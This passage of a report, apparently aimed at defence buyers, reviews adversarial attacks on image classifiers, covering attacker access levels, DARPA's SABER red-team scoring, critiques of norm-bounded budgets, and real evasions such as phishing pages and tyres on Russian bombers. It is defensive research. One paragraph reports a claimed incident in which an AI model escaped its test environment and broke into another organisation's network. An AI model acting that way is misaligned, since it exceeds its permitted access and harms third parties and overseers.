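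Secrecy was a weak defence for this network, but Zhang and colleagues warn that the result may not carry over to others. They suspect that CIFAR-10 is so uniform that any two networks trained on it come out alike, and real sensor data may vary more. They give no ε, so it is unclear whether a smaller budget would have widened the gaps. They describe the network as having 64 hidden layers in one place and three layers in another, so it is also unclear how far off the attacker's guess was. The one-point difference between knowing the data and knowing the architecture is too small to show which helps an attacker more.

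RAND's experiment also used an ordinary network, which even a crude attack can break. The attacker's knowledge mattered far more for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, where a white-box attack did about 40 points more damage than one built on an ordinarily trained copy, against ten points in RAND's test. With only two cases, it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the training and how much from the attacks. A buyer of a hardened system should still expect its score to depend heavily on the access the tester assumed.

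Zhang and colleagues tried two defences. In one, the developer splits the training data, trains several models, and replaces the one in service if an enemy steals it. With the data split three ways, each model had 10% to 12% accuracy under the attack that used no inside knowledge of the model, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the data. In the other, the system scrambled each image's pixels in a way the attacker could not easily copy. This made attacks much less effective but reduced the network's accuracy by 20%. The scrambling presumably works only while it stays secret, because an attacker who knew the pattern could calculate gradients through it.

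### What an enemy could get from a fielded weapon

An enemy facing a weapon in service can put its own vehicles in front of the sensor, but it usually can't see the model's scores or even its label. At best it can watch whether the weapon reacts, and a drone that flies past may have failed to detect the vehicle or may have held fire to conserve its munition. An attack designed for an online service that returns an answer to every upload is therefore a poor model of this enemy, which has better ways to develop an attack.

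An enemy could gain query access by capturing a weapon. Debenedetti and colleagues note that label-only attacks suit someone who physically holds a device whose hardware protects the model, such as a phone that recognises its owner. Flagged queries then carry no extra penalty, unless the device is designed to lock itself. At ten queries a second, an enemy could make 100,000 in under three hours. A contract that limits the tester to a few hundred queries would therefore be hard to justify for expendable drones that regularly come down in enemy territory. If the enemy can also extract the weights, it has white-box access.

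An attacker could also steal the model without touching the weapon. An intruder in the developer's network could copy the weights or the training data. An attacker who can query the model could imitate it by training a substitute on its answers. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) cites an overview of 40 papers on this kind of copying, most of which needed between 100 and 100,000 queries.

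The enemy could also train a substitute model on its own data. It can photograph its own vehicles as often as it likes and may have more images of them than the weapon's developer, though perhaps not from the same sensor. The developer may also have started from a public model. In a survey by Grosse and colleagues, 48.1% of practitioners fine-tuned a third party's model on their own data. An enemy that guesses which public model the developer used can download it and train its substitute from that model.

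### How much access do real systems give?

Between April and July 2023, Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who build AI systems in industry. They asked each person what outsiders could access in one of their projects, and compared the answers with what published attacks assume. 4.1% reported the access that a white-box attack needs, and 34.6% reported enough for a black-box attack. They also compared the reported query limits with an overview of 11 black-box attacks, some of which use scores and some only labels.

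| Queries an outsider may make | Share of practitioners | Published attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | |

The other 19.1% of practitioners did not answer. Hardly any system had a query limit in the range that most attacks needed, and Grosse and colleagues conclude that research is often "too generous with the attacker". The mismatch is smaller than it looks in the table, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows 5,000. The last three rows add up to about 24% of practitioners, who allowed enough queries for ten of the 11 attacks.

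A further 7.4% let outsiders submit inputs but not see the results, which is close to the position of an enemy driving past a sensor. Grosse and colleagues therefore call for more study of transfer attacks.

The study recruited participants through social media, personal contacts and online groups, and the largest industries it lists are healthcare, cybersecurity and car-making, so the sample provides little direct evidence about weapons. The bigger problem for a military reader is that the questions were about access that a company grants. An intelligence service can seek access without permission, and a model that is closed to the public may still be stolen.

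### The case for assuming full knowledge

Security engineers have an old argument for testing against an attacker who has full access to the system. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system should not depend on secrecy and should be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Only the key needs to stay secret, and the users can change it. Applied to AI, the argument is that a weapon will serve for years, its makers can't guarantee that nobody will capture or copy it, and a leak may go unnoticed, so a test should assume full access in order to remain valid after a leak.

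The argument is stronger for AI than for ciphers in one respect. A new key makes a stolen one useless, but replacing a stolen model may help little because attacks transfer between models. For example, RAND's network lost 55 points to an attacker who had never seen it.

With white-box testing, the buyer also does not have to forecast the enemy's access. A system that withstands the best white-box attack at a given ε withstands any attacker with less access at the same ε, but the tester still has to find that best attack.

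A white-box rate can't predict how often a particular enemy will succeed. Suppose a hardened detector fails in 60% of white-box cases and 10% of transfer cases. The 10% matters most to a commander deciding whether to use it next week against an enemy who has probably never obtained one, but a buyer deciding whether to field 5,000 of them for ten years should care more about the 60%. The 50-point gap measures how much the system relies on secrecy, and finding it requires testing at both levels of access.

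### DARPA's SABER programme

SABER is taking this approach with real ground vehicles and drones in field exercises. According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), researchers in most earlier demonstrations had access to the AI's inner workings.

The red team will attack the same systems with different amounts of information about them. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) lists white-box, gray-box, black-box and hidden-box access. Gray-box usually means partial knowledge, and hidden-box is apparently DARPA's name for no access to the model. The attackers may learn from their own results but can't consult the defenders. DARPA also expects them to gain access as part of the attack, for example by hacking a sensor to corrupt its images or by placing a printed patch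 in the scene.

DARPA sets no advance limit on computing but counts it against the team. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, gives the score as:

R = 1 / (θP × P + θT × T + θC × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one, so a lower P means more damage. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, scaled so that they can be added to P, and the three weights θ add up to one. With equal weights, an attack that cuts a vehicle to a fifth of its normal speed, with T and C both at 0.8, scores about 1.7. One that only halves the speed, with T at 0.3 and C at 0.1, scores about 3.3. The score can therefore rise because attacks got cheaper, even if they do less harm, so anyone reading a SABER score should ask for P separately.

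For drones, Bastian's slides measure performance by the mission failure rate under attack and by the success rate without an attack. Taken literally, this means a more damaging attack would raise P and lower the team's score, so DARPA presumably means the success rate in both cases.

SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes a schedule of four months of planning, nine months of exercises with ground vehicles, nine with drones, and a short closing stage. Each nine-month block has four experiments, and the aim is to raise R by 20% over the first experiment by the third and by 40% by the fourth. DARPA awarded BAE Systems a $3.9 million contract in early 2026, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported that February. In May, the software company Kitware (2026)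 announced a $4 million contract to develop physical attacks. If the schedule began in February, the ground-vehicle exercises would run from mid-2026 to early 2027.

The programme had no public results by early December 2026, and there may never be many, because it is classified as secret and DARPA must approve any publication. Until some appear, buyers have no public measurement of how much an attacker's access affects the success of attacks on a fielded military system. Buyers who can see classified results should ask for the scores at each access level.

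### Skill and access

AI agents could make attacks easier by giving attackers skills or access they lack.

An attacker who already has a model's weights needs less skill than before, even without an agent, because AutoAttack is free and has no settings to tune. Adapting an attack to an unfamiliar defence is harder. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate this, but a buyer shouldn't rely on that conclusion now that agents can write and test their own code. DARPA also wants to automate part of the job, and Bastian describes the intended end product of its SABER programme as an agent that recommends attack techniques and tools for a given system. The agent would reduce the skill an attacker needs, but the attacker would still have to obtain information about the system.

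The clearest evidence from 2026 on attackers' access comes from Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier*, which reports that a leading AI model can carry out a complete intrusion into a real network without human help. It also describes a July incident in which a model escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's network. Booz Allen is a consultancy with a commercial interest in the subject, and breaking into a network is a different task from fooling a classifier. But an enemy would steal weights or training data through a network intrusion, so agents that are good at intrusion make the white-box assumption more realistic for any model stored on a connected computer.

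An expert AI agent with no captured weapon, no stolen files and no way to see the system's answers can only work on a substitute model, as a human expert would. A tester can therefore assume an expert attacker at every level of access and vary only the access. A low success rate that depends on the attacker being unskilled is likely to be out of date long before the weapon is.

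## Judging whether a small-norm limit describes an attacker

Testers usually justify a small-norm limit by saying that a person wouldn't notice a change of that size. If nobody can see the change, the picture still shows the same thing, so the original label is still correct and a different answer from the model is a mistake. Nobody would step in to stop the attack either. This reasoning assumes that people miss small changes, that small changes don't affect the correct label, and that an attacker needs to stay unnoticed.

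### Do people miss small changes?

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, found that images that look alike are not reliably close in an Lp norm, and that images close in the norm do not reliably look alike.

They showed that similar-looking images can be far apart in L2 and L-infinity distance by measuring two 32 by 32 pictures that other researchers had shifted and rotated slightly. A person would still see a dog and a horse, but a classifier labelled them a cat and a truck. Each altered picture was at least 15.83 from its original in L2 and at least 0.87 in L-infinity, compared with customary budgets of 0.5 and 0.031. Moving a picture slightly changes the value at almost every pixel position, although the scene is the same.

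A change in lighting also produces a large norm. If every value in a CIFAR-10 image rises by 20 brightness levels, the change is 20/255 in L-infinity, which is 2.5 times the usual budget of 8/255. In L2 it is about 4.3, nearly nine times the usual budget of 0.5. According to *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), models hardened against L-infinity attacks are still vulnerable to small rotations and shifts. A drone's camera produces both constantly, so robust accuracy measured at 8/255 doesn't cover them.

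Recolouring is a less clear case. Some attacks repaint parts of a picture that could plausibly be any colour, such as a wall in the background. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, showed 346 people images from three recolouring attacks and three attacks based on image generators, and none of the six produced images that passed as unmodified. People may notice a recoloured wall even though it doesn't change what the picture shows.

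Sharif and colleagues tested whether images close in a norm look alike by asking 399 people online to choose one of ten labels for each image. One group saw unaltered images, another saw images altered to fool a classifier, and a third saw images altered by about the same amount to fool people as well.

| Norm and size of change | Images | People's accuracy, unaltered | Altered to fool the classifier | Altered to fool people too |
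|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, 4% to 5% of pixels | Handwritten digits | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, 6 | CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity, 0.1 | CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The L0 result is striking because a member of the team made those images by hand in a photo editor, and almost nobody recognised the original digits. The CIFAR-10 results are weaker evidence about today's budgets, because the L2 change of 6 is 12 times the customary limit and the L∞ change of 0.1 is more than three times the customary 8/255. Sharif and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to fool people at lower limits.

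Other researchers have tested the customary budget by asking viewers whether an image had been altered. Their results disagree.

| Images | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of birds | Most altered images spotted | Over 80% spotted | Not tested |
| Photographs of faces | Viewers at chance | Viewers wrong 39% of the time | Viewers wrong 12% of the time |
| Images made to fool vision-language models | Not tested | 27% spotted | 42% spotted |

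Redgrave and Czajka (2025) recruited 330 people for the bird study in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*. Each person saw ten photographs in five versions, one unaltered and four with changes of 1/255 to 8/255, so they could compare versions of the same bird. Four out of five images were altered, so someone who always answered "perturbed" would usually have been right. People weren't doing that, because they mostly missed the smallest changes.

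The face study comes from *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), which used 30 pairs of original and altered photographs at each budget. The lowest detection rates are from *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), in which people missed most of the altered images even though they knew some were altered. The same paper compared four attacks at 16/255. Ten people picked the 20 images that seemed most altered from a set of 40 altered images. They picked 84% of the images from one attack and only about 30% of those from two others, so attacks with the same ε can differ greatly in visibility.

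At 8/255, whether people notice the change depends on the image, the attack and what they can compare it with. An operator watching a live feed has no unaltered copy, so the 80% in the bird study is probably too high for that setting. Some researchers have become more careful about calling changes imperceptible. *RAID* (2025), a set of altered images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, uses budgets from 8/255 to 32/255 and does not describe any of them that way.

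### Does the correct label stay the same?

An attacker could also make a visible change that doesn't alter the correct label, and the test would still be sound. The norm would then serve only to guarantee that the label stays the same, which is how *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) uses it. The L-infinity norm does this better than other norms on some examples. Goodfellow shows a handwritten 7 and 9 that are only 3.21 apart in L2 but 0.996 apart in L-infinity, almost the maximum. Changing all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.25 gives an L2 size of 7, and people can still read the result. An L2 budget large enough to allow that change would also let the attacker turn the 7 into the 9.

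An L-infinity limit doesn't guarantee that the correct label stays the same either. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues reversed the usual attack by changing what a person sees in the picture, within the budget, while the model's answer stayed the same. A normal robustness test would count that answer as correct. They call these pictures invariance-based adversarial examples, because the model's answer doesn't respond to a change that matters.

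Their program works on handwritten digits. To change an 8, it takes the training images of other digits, lines each one up with the 8 using small shifts and rotations, and picks the closest. It then alters the 8 to look more like that image, within the budget. The L0 version sorts the differences into clusters of pixels and keeps only the clusters needed to change the digit, about 26 pixels on average. Forty people labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. The attack succeeded on 55 of 100 images in L0 and on 21 of 100 in L-infinity at a budget of 0.3.

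Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested a classifier whose developers had proved an accuracy of at least 87% against any L-infinity change of up to 0.4. On 100 images that a program had altered within that limit, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On 50 images that one of the researchers altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but the 87% figure also relied on the assumption that changes within the limit wouldn't alter the right answer.

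Training against a norm can make this failure more common. Tramèr and colleagues looked at images that people labelled differently after a perturbation within a budget of 0.3. An undefended classifier agreed with people on 33% of them, and one adversarially trained at 0.3 agreed on none. Jacobsen and colleagues illustrate how this happens with a classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white. It is very robust in L-infinity because few small changes cross the rounding threshold. But two images that a person would read as a 1 and a 4 can be identical after rounding, so the classifier must give both the same answer.

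A better measure of distance would not remove the problem entirely. Suppose someone had a measure under which every picture was closer to all pictures with the same correct label than to any picture with a different one. They could then classify every picture correctly by keeping one labelled example of each class and returning the label of the nearest example. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that building such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task.

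Digits allow much larger budgets than photographs, and 0.3 is nearly ten times 8/255. The best evidence at 8/255 is the human study by Bartoldson and colleagues. Three researchers from the team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 CIFAR-10 images that had fooled the team's best model. An image counted as valid if two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence, which left 727 invalid images. About 39% of these clearly showed an object of the wrong class and had misled most of the people as well as the model. The rest showed nothing recognisable. Leaving out the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, so the attack success rate over all images falls from 26.3% to 20.5%.

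A buyer shouldn't apply this correction to every model. These images came from attacks on one of the most robust classifiers available, and Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on hardened networks fooled people more easily. Attacks on a weak model probably change an image's correct label less often, so the 8/255 limit may be fair for testing a weak model but not a strong one.

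Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, reports a similar effect with another defended classifier. Fort showed a lecture audience two successful attacks within 8/255 and a short list of possible labels. Most people agreed with the classifier, labelling an image of a house as a road and an image of the sea as a mountain. Two images and one lecture audience are weak evidence, but they agree with Bartoldson and colleagues' results.

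Fort's note also shows that an attack can exceed its stated budget. Other researchers had reported cutting the same defence's accuracy to near zero at 8/255. Their program ran up to 20 rounds and measured the limit in each round from the previous round's altered image, so the total change could reach 160/255. The researchers acknowledged the mistake. A buyer can guard against this by asking the tester for the largest change measured between any original image and its altered copy.

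The original label is least reliable when the object is small. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a change with a small L2 norm can completely cover a small object. Suppose a vehicle fills five by five pixels of a 224 by 224 surveillance image and differs from the road by 0.3 in each colour value. Painting it out changes the image by about 2.6 in L2, within the customary ImageNet budget of 3.0. A detector that then reports an empty road is right about the image it received, yet the test would count this as a successful attack. A 4/255 L-infinity budget would allow this only if the vehicle was already within four brightness levels of its background.

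Testers can check for changed labels by asking people who haven't seen the originals to label a sample of the successful attacks. If they don't choose the original label for an attack, testers should remove it from the count.

### Does the attacker have to stay unnoticed?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) ask what real attackers are free to do. They describe five kinds of game between an attacker and a defender that differ in which inputs the attacker may use.

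| Kind of input | What limits the attacker | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Nobody may be able to tell the altered input from the one the attacker was given | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | The input the attacker was given must keep its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | The input must look genuine | Disguising a banned person's face while guards watch the entrance |
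| Content-constrained input | The input must carry a certain kind of content | Spam, or malware that still works |
| Unconstrained input | Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

The norm limit comes closest to describing an attacker whose changes must be indistinguishable from the original. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would face that requirement and found no compelling example. Attackers often benefit from being harder to notice, since they may get away with the attack for longer, but they can settle for a visible change if an invisible one doesn't work. For example, someone streaming a pirated boxing match can crop it oddly because viewers will put up with it.

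They also examined the examples that researchers most often use to motivate norm limits. An attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. A driver who wants to avoid a speeding fine can obscure the number plate with simulated mud or a spray that overexposes the photograph, and this would work even if a person read the plates.

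The simplest attack, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, is to supply unaltered natural inputs until the model gets one wrong. Hardening a model often makes this attack easier. The RobustBench example model gets 10.3% of unaltered images wrong, compared with 5.2% for a classifier with no special training. If an attacker could present ten independent natural views, the chance of at least one error would be about 66% for the hardened model and 41% for the ordinary one.

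Robustness to small-norm changes also gave little protection against crude ones. Gilmer and colleagues drew a single line at a random angle across handwritten digits and tested the L-infinity classifier by Mądry and colleagues, then the strongest defence on that dataset. It took a median of six tries to cause an error. When they altered only the background pixels, leaving the digit readable, the classifier's accuracy fell to zero.

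Goodfellow disagrees with his co-authors about natural errors. In a separate passage, he argues that the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can easily find them, repeat them and transfer them to other models. Norm-bounded attacks often produce errors with all three properties. He suggests choosing a model by estimating how often an attacker will be present.

The calculation is simple. If an attacker alters a share q of the inputs, the expected error is:

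(1 − q) × error without an attack + q × error under attack

For the ordinary classifier the two errors are 5.2% and 100%, and for the RobustBench example they are 10.3% and 40.5%. The hardened model has the lower expected error once q is above about 8%. Hardening reduces accuracy on unaltered images much more for bird photographs, which need finer distinctions. In tests by Redgrave and Czajka, standard adversarial training cut one network's accuracy on unaltered photographs from 73.7% to 34.6%, and raised its accuracy at 8/255 only from 0% to 4.6%. Even with the most favourable of the six hardening methods they tried, an attacker would have to alter about 79% of the inputs at 8/255, or about 27% at 1/255, before hardening lowered the expected error.

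A system that distinguishes similar vehicles may be closer to the bird case than to CIFAR-10, though a developer with more training data could probably lose less accuracy. The calculation also assumes that the attacker uses exactly the attack in the test, which excludes an enemy who covers a tank with a tarpaulin.

### A weapon with and without a reviewer

Suppose a munition chooses its own target and nobody watches its camera feed. An enemy tank crew has to keep the tank able to move and fire, so its attack is content-constrained. Otherwise the crew can change the tank's appearance as much as it likes, with bright paint, branches or scrap metal that breaks up the outline. It can also choose when to move and which side to show. Nobody compares the tank with an unaltered picture of itself, so the crew has no reason to keep the change small. A norm-bounded test leaves out the easiest things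 the crew could do.

Adding a human reviewer may change little, depending on what the reviewer sees. If the software forwards only the vehicles it detects, the reviewer never sees a tank it missed, however strange the tank looks. The reviewer can catch false targets, so a decoy would have to look like a real vehicle to a person too. This is a non-suspicious attack, and the enemy would build the decoy from scratch instead of slightly altering an existing object.

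If the reviewer watches the whole feed, the enemy has to fool both the reviewer and the software at once. Gilmer and colleagues discuss an intruder facing a face-recognition camera and a guard, and conclude that the intruder's best option is a disguise that fools both. The battlefield equivalent is ordinary camouflage. Reviewers expect mud and netting on military vehicles, so even a very visible change might not arouse suspicion.

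A small-norm limit better describes an attacker who has broken into the data link between the camera and the software. This attacker can change stored pixel values directly, and may want to stay in the system for months while operators watch the same pictures. An obvious change would lead somebody to investigate. Redgrave and Czajka make the related point that the smallest changes are the most dangerous where a human operator could otherwise spot something odd and work out why the system failed.

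But the norm limit isn't a perfect fit here either. An intruder with full control of the feed could replay an hour of empty road, which would look normal to the operators but be a very large change in any norm. Keeping the change small wouldn't get the intruder past a cryptographic check on the video, which detects a change of a single bit. The limit is most realistic for an intruder who has to leave the live scene recognisable, for example because operators are comparing it with another sensor. A buyer worried about this intruder should set ε by testing what its own operators notice on their own screens. The figure might be 4/255 or lower, and it could differ for video, where a change might flicker from frame to frame.

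### What norm limits are good for

For a buyer, the most important argument for norm limits is that they set a minimum. A change too small to see preserves the content, so a model that can't withstand it can't be safe against an attacker who can make larger changes. This is correct if the attacker can edit the stored image and the label really stays the same. But a tank crew can't control individual pixel values, so failing at 8/255 doesn't show that the crew could fool the system. Passing shows even less, because Gilmer and colleagues' random lines defeated a classifier that had passed.

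Hardening a model to reach the minimum can also make it less accurate on ordinary inputs or cause it to ignore changes that matter. A buyer who demands robustness at 8/255 from a weapon that will face only physical attacks may therefore get a worse weapon.

Researchers have a stronger case for using a norm limit, because it assumes that nearby images share a label and so lets a computer label altered images without asking anyone. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant the norm-bounded attack as an easy-to-score toy problem and hoped that its solutions would carry over to harder ones. Gilmer and colleagues credit the clear rules with making follow-up research easier. But the best solutions mostly train directly on the score, and seem not to carry over to other threat models. According to *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), it is still an open question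 whether robustness to small changes helps against large ones that keep the label.

Norm-bounded attacks are also useful for studying how models generalise. Models that change their answers after tiny edits have learned something different from what people see, and finding out why is worthwhile even if no enemy ever uses the attack. Goodfellow adds that this basic research may later matter for security, and Jacobsen and colleagues, though critical of the norm, call robustness to norm-bounded changes "a useful benchmark task". These are good reasons to publish scores at 8/255, but they don't support claiming that a system with a high score is secure.

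### Other ways to limit the attacker

Some researchers replace the norm with a measure meant to match human vision. Structural similarity (SSIM) scores how alike two images are, up to 1 for a perfect match. LPIPS uses a trained neural network to estimate how different two images are. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) found an average LPIPS distance of 0.067 for attacks at 8/255, against 0.074 for cropping two pixels off an image and resizing it. Measured in L-infinity, the crop would usually be a far larger change than the attack.

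These measures can also be wrong. Sharif and colleagues found an SSIM of only 0.36 between the horse and its slightly rotated copy. Two pictures of different animals scored 0.89, while one of them and a noisy copy of itself scored only 0.77. Gilmer and colleagues point out that learned measures rely on neural networks, when the test is supposed to find out whether neural networks can be fooled.

Fazlija and colleagues instead ask people to rate how modified images look. They count a change as imperceptible if the average rating for the altered images is within 0.2 of the rating for real images. They designed the study to take each participant about 18 minutes. A tester could not ask people about every step of an automated search, but could check a sample of the finished attacks this way.

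Other researchers test several norms together, or add rotations and shifts to a norm-bounded attack. This covers more of what an attacker might do, but Sharif and colleagues warn that it doesn't fix the norms' flaws. If the L2 and L-infinity limits each allow changes that would lead people to label an image differently, a test that accepts changes within either limit will allow all of them. A test that accepts only changes within both limits will exclude even more harmless changes, such as small shifts, than either limit does alone.

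*Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* argues that testing on any single, easily defined type of change is probably not enough. Gilmer and colleagues suggest testing on changes that the developer didn't prepare for. The tester lists several families of change that preserve the content, such as rotations, lines across the image, new backgrounds and altered colours. The developer may train on some of them, and the tester keeps the others secret until the test.

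Gilmer and colleagues don't expect this to stop an intelligent attacker, partly because random changes usually do less damage than changes chosen to cause an error. A tester can narrow that gap by searching within each family of changes, for example by trying every angle up to ten degrees and recording the worst result instead of picking one angle at random.

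## Comparing the test with attacks seen outside the laboratory

In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real attacker who needed to make changes too small to see, and found no compelling example. Researchers have since examined the logs of a security product in use, and Russian forces have begun disguising aircraft and trucks in ways that seem meant to confuse machine vision. None of the attacks on record clearly fits a perturbation budget like 8/255.

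### Phishing pages that confused a detector

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held over 1,600 reports of AI failures. The term "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. They then turned to a company that sells a detector for phishing pages, which imitate well-known websites to steal passwords. The detector uses separate image classifiers for tasks such as recognising the logo or finding the login form. When it is unsure about a page, it passes the page to human analysts.

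In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages. Two researchers reviewed about 4,600 of them to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. The rest were unlike the training data, for instance because a company had a new logo. In those 100 pages, attackers had restyled the company's name (25 pages), blurred the logo (23), cropped it or other elements (20), left out the name (16) or left out the logo (13). Some pages combined several tricks. None of these tricks requires computing a gradient, and phishers have used many of them for decades against software that reads text in images.

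The sample would miss a perfect attack, though, because the detector would be confident that the page was harmless and the analysts would never see it. Apruzzese and colleagues also admit that they can't be certain how the pages were made. In their conference slides, they answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

Later studies found similar tricks. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) identified 13 kinds of manipulation, often involving the logo, in real phishing pages that detectors had missed. *TraceScope* (2026) describes attackers who use a generic "security update" page with no logo. Existing visual detectors caught at most about 12% of these pages.

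The attackers did not try very hard to be subtle either. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024), participants saw pages drawn from the same 100 and spotted them more easily than ordinary phishing pages. The participants knew the study was about phishing, so real victims would probably notice less. Among pages altered in the laboratory, people noticed added typing errors more than a new background picture, although the picture changes far more pixels.

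### The rest of the system, and the attacker's time

Most published attacks target a single model, but a real attacker also has to get past the defences around it. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook fights spam in four layers, which look for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts, unusual activity and forbidden content, in that order. A blocked spammer typically can't tell which layer was responsible. The deep-learning classifiers that researchers usually attack are mostly in the last layer, so an attack success rate measured against the classifier alone would overstate how much spam gets through. Such a rate could also overstate how often an attack would fool a weapon that checks its camera against a second sensor.

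In a 2021 contest, teams altered ten phishing pages to fool seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams fooled every detector with every page, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The two-person team that used the fewest queries made its last submission on day 42, while the third-placed entrant, working alone, had finished by day 12. The winners had waited to see how others did, so 42 days exaggerates their effort. Still, a query budget doesn't account for the attacker's time or expertise, so a tester who reports only queries can't say how hard an attack was to develop.

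Apruzzese and colleagues make four recommendations:

- A threat model should state what the attacker knows about, and can do to, every component of the system.
- It should include the costs to attacker and defender, counting human time.
- Companies and academics should work together, since few researchers can test real systems.
- Researchers should publish their code, and others should treat mistakes in it as something to learn from.

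The first two are the most useful to a buyer. They would also drop the terms "white-box" and "black-box", because they found papers that used "white-box" both for attackers who had the training data and for attackers who didn't. A requirement could instead specify whether the attacker has perfect, limited or zero knowledge of each named component.

### Eight cases presented as real

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) reviews eight cases that others had presented as real-world attacks on AI, most of them from ATLAS, a public catalogue kept by the US research organisation MITRE. For each case, it examines whether somebody had carried out the attack with harmful intent and whether an attacker had an easier way to reach the same goal.

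Most of the cases failed one of these tests. Academics had designed a printed pattern for a hat that defeats face recognition, but a guard who sees a large sticker on someone's forehead will suspect that the person is hiding something. The clearest crime took place in China, where thieves used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a government tax office's face recognition, and took $77 million through false invoices. They made a new image instead of slightly altering an existing one.

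One case is closer to that of an enemy with a captured weapon. Security researchers studied Cylance, an antivirus product, and worked out what text its list of trusted programs contained. Cylance then classified malware with that text added as harmless. The researchers could do this because anyone could obtain the product and take it apart. Raff and colleagues say that hardening the model was one of the few workable remedies.

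They generally advise companies to avoid hardened models. They support this with a break-even calculation much like Goodfellow's, except that they assume a hardened model is no less accurate on attacked inputs than on ordinary ones. If an ordinary model is 95% accurate and attackers account for 1% of its inputs, hardening raises overall accuracy only if it lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs by less than 0.95 percentage points.

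But if an error under attack is ten times as harmful as an ordinary error, the same calculation allows a loss of about 8.7 points. For a weapon, missing a missile launcher might well be worse than that. However, the assumption about hardened models is generous, since attacks still succeed against all of them. Raff and colleagues exempt governments from their advice because governments face hostile states that can pursue many kinds of attack at once, so a military buyer shouldn't rely on the paper's title.

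More recent evidence is mostly about attacks that don't touch the model's input. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025) of Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, argue that an intruder with access to the computers will often find it more practical to tamper with the AI's software or files than to calculate an adversarial example. Their examples include more than 100 malicious models found in early 2024 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, where more were still turning up a year later. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) test software that detects network intruders against white-box attacks, but they call white-box access "highly unrealistic" in practice because outsiders can't even query such software.

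### Tyres, paint and dummies in Ukraine

In autumn 2023 observers noticed tyres laid across the wings and bodies of Russian Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers at the Engels-2 air base. Ukrainian drones had attacked the base many times. Ukraine was also beginning to use missiles with infrared imaging seekers, which compare the scene ahead with a stored library of targets. Some thought the tyres were shields, and others that they were meant to confuse the seekers.

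The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* treats a September 2024 remark by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, as settling why Russia puts tyres on its aircraft. Moore said that with tyres on the wings "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". Business Insider took the remark more cautiously, as a statement that the tactic can work. SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?* points out that Russia has never explained the tyres. Moore's remark therefore supports the effect on computer vision, but Russia's purpose is a well-informed inference. None of these accounts describes a missile that missed because of tyres.

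The War Zone also reports bomber silhouettes painted on the tarmac at Engels-2, a submarine silhouette with a fake sail at a naval base, and new paint schemes on Black Sea Fleet warships. It infers the same purpose for all of them.

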